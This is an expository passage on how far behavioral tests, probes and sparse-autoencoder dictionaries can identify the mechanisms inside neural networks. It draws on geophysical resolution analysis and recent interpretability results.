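The formula covers only some models, but Khanbayov and colleagues prove that these are the only ones for which the ratio never depends on the original inputs. For example, if a model reports v₁ + v₂, doubling v₂ raises its answer by 50% when both inputs are 1, but by only 10% when v₁ is 9 and v₂ is 1. An average over many videos would then depend on the choice of videos as well as on the model.

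For log-linear policies, θ and θ′ produce the same record exactly when θ − θ′ lies in the null space of U, written ker U. With n inputs, evaluators need n independent tests to determine all the exponents. They can determine a single exponent θᵢ with fewer, but only if some weighted sum of the rows of U has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The same weighted sum of the log ratios then gives θᵢ. If no such sum exists, ker U contains a vector whose entry at position i is not zero. Adding multiples of this vector to θ can give θᵢ any value, including zero, without changing the record.

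Khanbayov and colleagues use three tests. The rows in the table are divided by the logarithm of the factor used.

| Test | What changes | Row of U | Correct effect on the reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The size of the whole picture, ruler included | (1, −1, 0) | None |
| Relabeling | The spacing that the ruler's marks represent | (0, 1, 0) | Changes by the same factor |
| Temporal relabeling | The frame rate stated in the prompt | (0, 0, 1) | Changes by the same factor |

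Resampling alone gives

R = ½[[1, −1, 0], [−1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0]].

Multiplying R by (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0). The tests therefore can't distinguish a model that measures correctly from one that always gives the same answer, since neither changes its answer when the picture grows. Each row of this R sums to zero, so none of the rows describes an average. The first row gives half the difference between θ₁ and θ₂.

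If the evaluators add relabeling, R becomes diag(1, 1, 0), the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. The two tests resolve the first two exponents but give no information about the third, so they can't distinguish a model with exponents (1, 1, 1) from one with (1, 1, 0), which ignores the frame rate. Relabeling alone would resolve θ₂ but wouldn't show whether a model with θ₂ = 0 ignores only the ruler or the entire video. Replacing a twofold change with a tenfold one doesn't help, because it only multiplies a row of U by a constant, which leaves R the same.

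The size of a change matters when the answers are noisy. Suppose a model has two inputs, and we use base-2 logarithms. One test doubles the first input, which gives the row (1, 0). Another doubles the first input and raises the second by about 7%, which gives (1, 0.1) because 2 to the power 0.1 is about 1.07. The rows are independent, so R is the identity matrix and the resolution is perfect. But the estimate of θ₂ is ten times the difference between the two log ratios. If each ratio has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of θ₂ is 10√2σ, or about 14σ. If the second test doubled both inputs, the error would be only about 1.4σ.

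Evaluators who can't make larger changes might add a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared exponents, the error of θ₂ falls to 4.7σ, but the estimate contains only about a third of the true θ₂. Anyone who saw only the smaller error would think the tests had measured θ₂ more precisely.

### The results for three models

Khanbayov and colleagues also asked the models what spacing the ruler's marks represented, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the labeled value. The labels gave the true spacing, half of it or twice it, each in a third of the cases. A model that doesn't use the ruler can be right in at most a third of the cases, because no answer is within 10% of two of these values, and random guessing can't do better on average. This bound applies to every policy, log-linear or not, provided nothing else in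 the input reveals the label. In general, the bound is the share of the most common condition, so it would rise to one half if the evaluators scored only two equally common labels.

All three models scored far below the bound. Over 27 clips, three labels and three wordings of the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B were each right in 0 of 243 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 1 of 240. They nearly always gave a round value of 0.5 or 1.0 millimeters, but the marks were a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimeters) apart. When Khanbayov and colleagues told the models to ignore the video and always report the true spacing, all three complied and scored exactly one third. Therefore, neither a score of zero nor a score of one third shows that a model tried to read the ruler.

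Only Qwen2.5-VL took all three tests, so only its exponents could be fully determined. But the model was not log-linear. When the evaluators halved the spacing on the ruler, the reported speed changed by an average factor of 0.794, which implies θ₂ = 0.33. When they doubled the spacing, the factor was 0.808, which implies θ₂ = −0.31. A model that measures correctly would give θ₂ = 1 both times. Khanbayov and colleagues attribute the contradiction to nearly constant answers that drift slightly between conditions.

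The second relabeling test added no independent row to U, but it showed that the formula behind U was wrong for this model. If the evaluators had only doubled the spacing, they could have reported θ₂ = −0.31 with no sign of this error. Evaluators therefore need independent tests to determine the exponents, and repeated tests of different sizes to check that the formula defining those exponents holds.

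The evidence comes from one type of scene, recorded in a single session. In a further experiment, Khanbayov and colleagues stated the scale in words instead of showing a ruler, and still none of the models responded correctly to the tests. So difficulty reading the ruler can't be the whole explanation.

Even a model with θ = (1, 1, 1) would reveal little about its mechanism, because the exponents describe how the answer depends on the inputs but not the steps that produce it. The model might multiply the pixels by the scale and then by the frame rate, or by the frame rate and then by the scale.

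### Why networks are harder than the Earth

A resolution matrix for a network's weights would apply only near one candidate solution, because a network's output is not a weighted sum of its weights. Menke (2022), in *The Linearized Resolution Matrix*, makes the general point that in a nonlinear problem the matrix changes from one solution to another. The network y = bax shows how much. Both a = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, b = 1 compute y = 6x. For x = 1, a small change in a changes the output b times as much, and a small change in b changes it a times as much. The row of sensitivities is therefore (3, 2) for the first network and (1, 6) for the second, which gives

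R = (1/13)[[9, 6], [6, 4]] and R = (1/37)[[1, 6], [6, 36]].

According to the first matrix, the data resolve a better than b, while according to the second, they resolve b almost perfectly and a hardly at all. We can't use the data to choose between the matrices, because both networks fit the data exactly. If both weights are positive, taking logarithms solves the problem, as it does for log-linear policies. The constraint becomes log a + log b = log 6, and the row is (1, 1) everywhere. But this depends on the network being a simple product, and no such conversion is known for networks in general.

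With ReLU, the data can also exclude settings that the sensitivities don't reveal. The unit 3·ReLU(2x − 1) gives 0 at x = 0.4, and small changes to its weights leave this output at 0. All the sensitivities are therefore zero, and so is R, even though the reading excludes some distant settings, such as a bias of +1, which would give an output of 5.4.

Geophysicists also face nonlinearity, but they often have a good starting model. Masters and Gubbins could treat the frequencies as weighted sums because existing Earth models were already close to the truth. They still had to treat every frequency as uncertain by at least 0.05%, because the nonlinear terms they left out would otherwise have mattered. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) say in *A concept for the global assessment of tomographic resolution and uncertainty* that a complete analysis of resolution is often impractical for strongly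 nonlinear problems.

For some nonlinear problems, it is still possible to calculate how many tests are enough. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that if a network has q parameters and computes an analytic function (a very smooth kind, which excludes the kinks of ReLU), its outputs for 2q + 1 inputs are enough to determine the function. That is 27 inputs for 13 parameters, and about two billion for a billion parameters. The result also assumes exact outputs and a known architecture, and it does not show that the weights can be determined.

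An investigator may not know the sensitivity functions. Calculating them for a network's weights requires a candidate network close to the true one, which an outsider with only a behavioral record doesn't have.

The idea of a blurred average also fails for networks, because the average of two networks that fit the same tests may not fit them. On the scale, the average of two pairs that fit the reading also fits it. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) average to (2, 2). But consider the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes y = x with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Swapping its two units changes both sets of weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output the same. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives all zeros, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

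It isn't clear what an average of algorithms would be. A network might add numbers on a clock face by the Clock method or the Pizza method, but no procedure lies 30% of the way from one to the other. Resolution analysis can deal only with numerical properties of an algorithm. One such property, which Zhong and colleagues measured in their networks, is how strongly the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers being added.

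### Resolution kernels for language models

No one appears to have published Backus–Gilbert resolution kernels for a language model. *Neural Networks Asymptotic Behaviours for the Resolution of Inverse Problems* (2024) compares neural networks with the Backus–Gilbert method, but it uses the networks to solve inverse problems in physics rather than treating a network as the unknown to be inferred.

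Some of the necessary calculations have already been done for activations. The Jacobian of a network's later layers is a matrix that shows how a small change in each activation changes those layers' output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports 768 exact Jacobians for each of four open language models, computed from the middle to the last block of layers. For each such matrix J, J⁺J would show which combinations of middle-layer activations one could recover from the last block's output, but only for small changes around one position in one text.

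Researchers also use these matrices to show which words an activation makes more likely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which does this by averaging the Jacobian over many prompts. The average would be a poor basis for a resolution matrix. If a change raises a word's score on one prompt and lowers it equally on another, its average effect is zero, even though the output changes both times.

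*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) comes closer to an argument about what tests can resolve. A steering vector v is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior, for example to make it more formal. If adding another vector v₀ has no first-order effect on the output (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect, so that effect can't be used to tell which of them represents formality. In tests on two models and five traits, adding random vectors at right angles to v made little difference, on average about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other.

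That experiment doesn't establish that the added vectors lie in the null space of J. With J = [1, 1], the vector (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0) but still changes the output. The trait scores might also miss changes in other aspects of the text. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the variation in the activations, not from J itself. Directions in which activations vary little may still affect the output strongly, so their estimate doesn't replace a resolution matrix.

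## What do probes and feature dictionaries add to behavior?

A researcher who can record a network's activations can distinguish mechanisms that no behavioral test can. One recording at x = 0.5 distinguishes the two networks for y = x with kinks at 0 and at 1, because we know both candidates completely. In a language model, each layer has hundreds or thousands of activations per word, and nobody knows in advance what they encode. A probe tests whether the activations contain a property the researcher has named, such as tense. A feature dictionary is a list of directions that an automatic procedure finds in the activations without labels.

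### What a probe's accuracy shows

To detect past tense from a layer's activations h, a linear probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

s = w·h + b, P(past) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b until the correct labels get high probabilities, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

High accuracy on new sentences shows that the property is decodable, meaning that such a probe can read it from the activations. It does not show that the network uses the property. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is 3h₁. If h₂ is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for all others, a probe with the score h₂ − 0.5 classifies every sentence correctly, but changing h₂ never changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich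 catalogue of information present in activations. Much of the later work examines what can be learned from such a catalogue.

### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A powerful probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorizing each word's label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

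| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, and it learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer ranks higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognize individual words, which helps a probe memorize.

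*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't encode the random labels used in control tasks. Each word always gets the same label, so activations that identify the word also determine its label. Good performance on a control task might therefore reflect information in the activations as well as what the probe itself learned.

A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same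 position. It scores both by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

Instead of changing the labels, one can change the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture but random weights, and computing

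p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a Google language model from 2018, using 100 random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers.

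The right comparison depends on the question. For probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the paper kept Pythia-160m's trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. This comparison isolates what the trained layers add to the embeddings, but it doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates.

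### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting what the probes had found. If a probe reads a property along the direction w, one can replace the activations h by

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

so that w·h′ = 0. Other directions may still reveal the property, so the researchers train a new probe on h′, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they check whether the model can still predict words. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

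The table gives results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
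| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than guessing, which would have been right 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The damage from removing grammatical relations is weaker evidence that BERT uses them than it seems, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

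In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore rely slightly on phrase starts when it has to guess a word from its context.

The method deletes only information that linear probes can detect, and this may include other properties correlated with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but not for grammatical relations. Even if removing a property at the last layer does no harm, the model may still have used it in an earlier layer.

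### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Every choice of probe restricts what a researcher can find. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a restriction from the symmetries of the output layer. As Roeder and colleagues had shown under similar conditions, a linear map relates the last-layer activations of two models with the same outputs. Lee and Kondor allow for biases at the output as well, which gives

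h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix. They argue that if we can decode a property from one model, we should be able to decode it from the other with a probe of the same kind.

Suppose one model's last layer has two units with activations h₁ and h₂, and h₁ encodes tense. A second model's units have activations h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, with output weights adjusted to give the same outputs. A probe that reads only one unit finds tense in the first model but not in the second. A linear probe on both units finds it in both models, because half the sum of the second model's activations is h₁.

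Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a family contains the probe f(h), it also contains f(Ah + b) for every invertible A and every b. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of functions from one finite list. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

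The case of a single activation x shows why other functions fail. A family that contains ReLU(x) must also contain ReLU(x − t) for every t. These functions all have their kinks in different places, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and no finite list of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. Shifting e^x only multiplies it by a constant, since e^(x + t) = e^t · e^x, but stretching it gives e^(2x), e^(3x) and so on, which are again independent. By contrast, shifting and stretching x² gives (cx + t)² = c²x² + 2ctx + t², which is always a weighted sum of x², x and 1.

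The result depends heavily on the definition of "shallow". Hewitt and Liang's probes with ten hidden units can also be adjusted to fit any change of coordinates, because their first layer can absorb A and b. The definition excludes them because adding two of them may produce a probe that needs twenty units.

A linear probe can fail to detect a property even when the activations contain the information. Linear probes are polynomials of degree 1. Quadratic probes have degree 2, so they can also use products of two activations, which matter when a property depends on a comparison. If a and b are each 1 or −1, then ab is 1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. In Lee and Kondor's test on artificial data, linear probes detected equality with 50% accuracy and quadratic probes with 100%.

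Lee and Kondor then tested whether probes could detect number agreement between a subject and a verb in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They applied 30 linear probes to each word and combined the 60 scores, either linearly or with one product of two weighted sums. The product raised the AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points, from 0.755 to 0.955 in the largest model. However, they had paired subjects with verbs from different sentences so that the context would not reveal whether they agreed. Because Pythia never processed the two words together, its activations contained the number of each word, but the probe made the comparison.

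### What a set of probes can't detect

If the rows of a matrix W are the weights of several linear probes, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to the activations leaves every probe's score unchanged. Lee and Kondor call the set of such vectors the probe-invisible subspace. It is the null space of W, like the null space of the resolution matrix, except that the unknown is now a set of activations.

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and its only probe computes the score h₁ + 2h₂. The activations (3, 1) and (5, 0) both score 5. They differ by (2, −1), and adding any multiple of this vector leaves the score unchanged, so these multiples form the invisible subspace. The network may still use the difference that the probe misses. For example, if the next layer reads h₁, it receives 3 in one case and 5 in the other.

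A second probe with weights (1, 0) would leave no direction invisible. One with weights (2, 4) would add no information, since its score is always twice the first probe's. One with weights (1, 2.01) would technically remove the invisible direction, but small errors in the scores would cause large errors in the result, as with the two nearly identical scales. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend varying the probes rather than just adding more.

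They also prove that if probes on two models detect exactly the same properties, a linear map relates the visible parts of the two models' activations, even if the invisible parts have nothing in common. This suggests that researchers can move probes to a new model by running both models on the same unlabeled texts, fitting a linear map from the new model's activations to the visible part of the old one's, and applying the old probes to the mapped activations. Lee and Kondor used this method to transfer 11 probes trained on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral. The table gives the AUROC.

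| Property of the text | Qwen (original) | Mistral (transferred) | Untrained network (transferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Attempt to bypass safety rules | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Content that calls for moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The untrained network scored low, so the map alone doesn't produce these results. But the transferred probe for attempts to bypass safety rules would rank a real attempt above a harmless text only two-thirds of the time.

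In another test, Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of a set of eight probes. Only about 1% of the direction for this property lay in the visible part. Transfer through the visible part gave an AUROC of 0.68 on Mistral, while a map between the full activations gave 0.93. Lee and Kondor count the lower score as an advantage, because users can tell from it that the probes don't cover the property. In this case, though, users who acted on the low score would have given up a probe that worked.

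The theorem about coordinates covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor leave the symmetries of earlier layers as an open problem. In the two networks for y = x, no map of the form Ah + b takes the first network's hidden activations to the second's. As x rises from 0 to 2, the first network's activations move in a straight line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0). The second network's move from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then turn toward (1, 0), and such a map can't bend a straight line. Qwen and Mistral also give different outputs, so the success of the transfer is an experimental finding that the exact theorem doesn't guarantee.

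### Traces of answers the model has not given

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) used probes to look for knowledge that did not yet show in a model's behavior. The model was a small recurrent-depth transformer that runs the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. It learned to follow chains of relations in an artificial world, such as "the teacher of the neighbor of Anna", and each question had 40 possible answers. One version of the model received the questions as English-like sentences, and the other received them as abstract symbols.

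Lam-Muir trained linear probes to predict the right answer to questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. For the sentence version, the probes were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for uniform guessing, 2.5% for probes on an untrained model, and 4.8% for predicting from answer frequencies alone. For the symbol version, the probes were right 10.2% of the time, while both the untrained control and the frequency baseline gave 4.6%. The symbol result is more convincing because the sentence result exceeds the frequency baseline by less than one point. Even in the symbol version, the probes never correctly predicted 19 of the 40 answers. The activations contained weak information about some answers before the model gave them, but Lam-Muir stresses that the model may not have been using it.

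Probes trained at many points during training could show when this information develops. The sentence version needed 13,055 passes through its training data to master chains of three relations, then only 8 more to master chains of four. During the first stage, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation test questions right. The ability may still have been building up inside the model all along, and plotting the probes' accuracy over training could test this.

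Lam-Muir showed that such a curve would be invalid here. A question counts only while the model gets it wrong, so the set of questions changes as the model learns. If the model gets 100 questions wrong and the probe can read the answers to ten of them, the probe's accuracy is 10%. If the model then learns to answer those ten, they drop out, and the probe's accuracy falls to zero even if the activations for the other 90 haven't changed.

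In the actual experiment, about 9% of the questions dropped out in this way at each step. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that covered each of the 40 answers at least twice and remained unanswered over several checkpoints. No such set existed even for two consecutive checkpoints, so Lam-Muir did not compute the curve. A valid curve would need a fixed set of questions or an explicit model of how questions drop out.

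### Are the features in a dictionary unique?

Probes can find only the properties that someone thinks to label. Sparse autoencoders, the usual way to build a feature dictionary, need no labels. They rest on the hypothesis that a layer represents many more features than it has units, each as a direction in its activations, and that only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder approximates the activations x by a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1:

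x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

An encoder computes the strengths z from x, and most of them are zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

averaged over many activations. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features. Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

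*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no such procedure can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are always active with the same strength a, so the activations are always (a, a). A dictionary with the two true directions has a penalty of 2aλ. A dictionary with one diagonal direction reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41aλ, so training favors the wrong dictionary.

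Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness in practice by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions, and also its two decoder directions, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a layer of Pythia-160m. Even among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

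The amount of overlap depends on the dictionary's design and training. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty shown above, found more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with this penalty than with TopK, a newer design that allows a fixed number of active features. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

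Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. The model may have a very long list of true features, with each autoencoder finding a different part of it, or there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a single dictionary is not a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than as the set of features the model truly uses.

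With artificial data, researchers can compare a dictionary's features with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they reconstructed 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the true features, but TopK's success shows that recovery is possible under favorable conditions.

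### Readable features from random weights

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features make sense. In the usual automatic test, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to autoencoders for Pythia models with trained or random weights. The scores were similar in many settings. But they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random numbers at each occurrence.

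Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find, and that random layers may preserve it. The scores also didn't capture a difference between the features. Most features in random networks responded to one word or a few, whereas those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

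Other experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite one study in which the scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and another in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In their own experiments, the gap was wider for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. Readable features are therefore not always an artifact, but researchers need to compare a high score with a random network's score before treating it as evidence of learning.

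Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B but kept every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well at predicting properties of a text from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing the facts in the model's answers by changing features (0.73 against 0.72).

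This restriction still leaves room for learning. For example, a direction made of 0.8 parts of a random vector and 0.6 parts of a true feature at right angles to it meets the condition, and its cosine similarity with the true feature is 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, although predicting properties of a text sometimes worked as well as before. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself, and suggest that clearly beating these baselines would be stronger evidence that a new design has found real features.

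## When can behavior refute a proposed mechanism?

Behavior can refute a proposed mechanism by contradicting its predictions. If someone proposes that a lamp lights up after an odd number of switch presses, and it stays dark after three, the proposal is wrong unless the bulb is broken. A successful prediction is less informative because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. It confirms a proposed mechanism only partially, as Oreskes (1994) notes of computer models in the earth sciences.

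### Keeping every model that survives

No number of successful predictions can prove a theory, but a single contradicting observation can refute it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry, as summarized in Tarantola and Mosegaard's *Mathematical Basis for Physical Inference*. The geophysicist Albert Tarantola applied the idea to inverse problems in *Popper, Bayes and the inverse problem* (2006). He argued that investigators should propose many models, compute the data each would produce, and discard those that the observations contradict. The solution is the whole set of surviving models, not just the one that fits best.

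*Geological realism in hydrogeological and geophysical inverse modeling* (2017), a review that takes up Tarantola's proposal, stresses that the initial set must be very wide. If geologists can't tell whether a river or a delta deposited a layer of sand, they should keep both scenarios. They can then simulate what their instruments would record in each case and compare the main features with the real recordings.

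*The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (Caers, 2025) gives an example of the danger of keeping only one model. A transmitter sent electromagnetic signals into the ground, and 19 receivers recorded the response. The usual method produces one picture of the ground's conductivity, and a geologist outlines a body of rock in it that may contain ore. But other pictures match the recordings equally well, and the bodies in them differ in shape, size and orientation. Caers observes that companies that drill based on a single picture often find nothing of interest.

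### Weighting the survivors

Measurements contain errors, so a prediction is rarely just right or wrong. Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000), in *Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*, therefore give each model m a probability after seeing the data:

P(m | data) = k · P(m) · L(m).

P(m) is the model's prior probability, and k makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood L(m) is high if the model's predictions are close to the data. In the simplest case, where the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

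L(m) = exp(−S(m)/2), where S(m) = Σ ((predictionᵢ − observationᵢ)/σᵢ)².

Each σᵢ is the standard deviation of one measurement's error, and S(m) is called the misfit.

Suppose a scale reads 4 kilograms for two parcels together, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weight pairs (3, 1) and (2, 2) both predict 4, so their misfit is 0 and their likelihood is 1. The pair (2.5, 2) predicts 4.5, which is five standard deviations off. Its misfit is 25 and its likelihood is about 1 in 270,000, so the reading practically excludes it. The reading doesn't change the prior odds between (3, 1) and (2, 2).

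With many unknowns, nobody can list every model, so Mosegaard and Tarantola have a computer draw a large sample in which more probable models appear more often. The probability that the Earth has some feature is then the share of sampled models that have it.

These probabilities can depend on how investigators describe the unknown. If they consider all values of a network weight between 1 and 100 equally likely, the probability that it is below 10 is 9%. If they consider all values of its logarithm equally likely, the probability is 50%. *Inconsistency and Acausality in Bayesian Inference for Physical Problems* (2024) describes the principle that such a choice should not affect the result as one of the most important assumptions in physics. The choice changes the relative odds of the remaining candidates, but not how well each one fits the data.

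### How to test a mechanism in a network

Suppose a language model adds numbers below 1,000 and gets most sums right. It may carry as people do, so that a carry can pass through several columns. Or it may use a shortcut. For each digit of the answer, it would check only whether the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more, ignoring any carry into that column. We can test these hypotheses in five steps.

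1. Specify each mechanism fully enough to compute its answer to any sum. For 258 + 147, full carrying gives 405. The shortcut gives 305, because the tens column adds up to only 9 before it receives a carry from 8 + 7.
2. Find inputs on which the mechanisms disagree. Here these are the sums in which a column that adds up to 9 receives a carry, or 9% of all sums. A random test would waste 91% of its questions.
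3. Decide in advance how much error to tolerate. Bailer-Jones, in *Why science is not really about falsification*, objects to simple accounts of refutation because measurements are noisy and every model is only an approximation. We might allow each mechanism to be wrong about 5% of the answers. If such errors are independent, three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000.
4. Run the test on the inputs from step 2.
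5. Report every mechanism that survives. If the model solves nearly all these sums, we can reject the shortcut. Full carrying survives, but so does a mechanism that works out all the carries at once. Since both always give the right sum, only tests that go beyond the answers, such as altering activations, might distinguish them.

Performance tests often lack inputs on which rival mechanisms would produce different behavior. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment with simulated walking robots. Simple oscillators that ignored the robot's sensors did about as well on standard benchmarks as controllers that had learned to use them. With noise added to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

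### Shortcuts in language inference

An influential early test of this kind concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The pilot was called by the dentist" implies "The dentist called the pilot". A model could get this right by working out who called whom, or by saying yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that the standard training set, MNLI, did little to discourage this shortcut, with 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it.

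The two mechanisms give different answers about whether "The pilot called the dentist" implies "The dentist called the pilot". McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. Some pairs tested narrower versions of the shortcut, such as accepting any unbroken string of words from the first sentence as implied by it.

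"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, that had scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's own test. The models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but usually right less than 10% of the time when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have achieved 50%.

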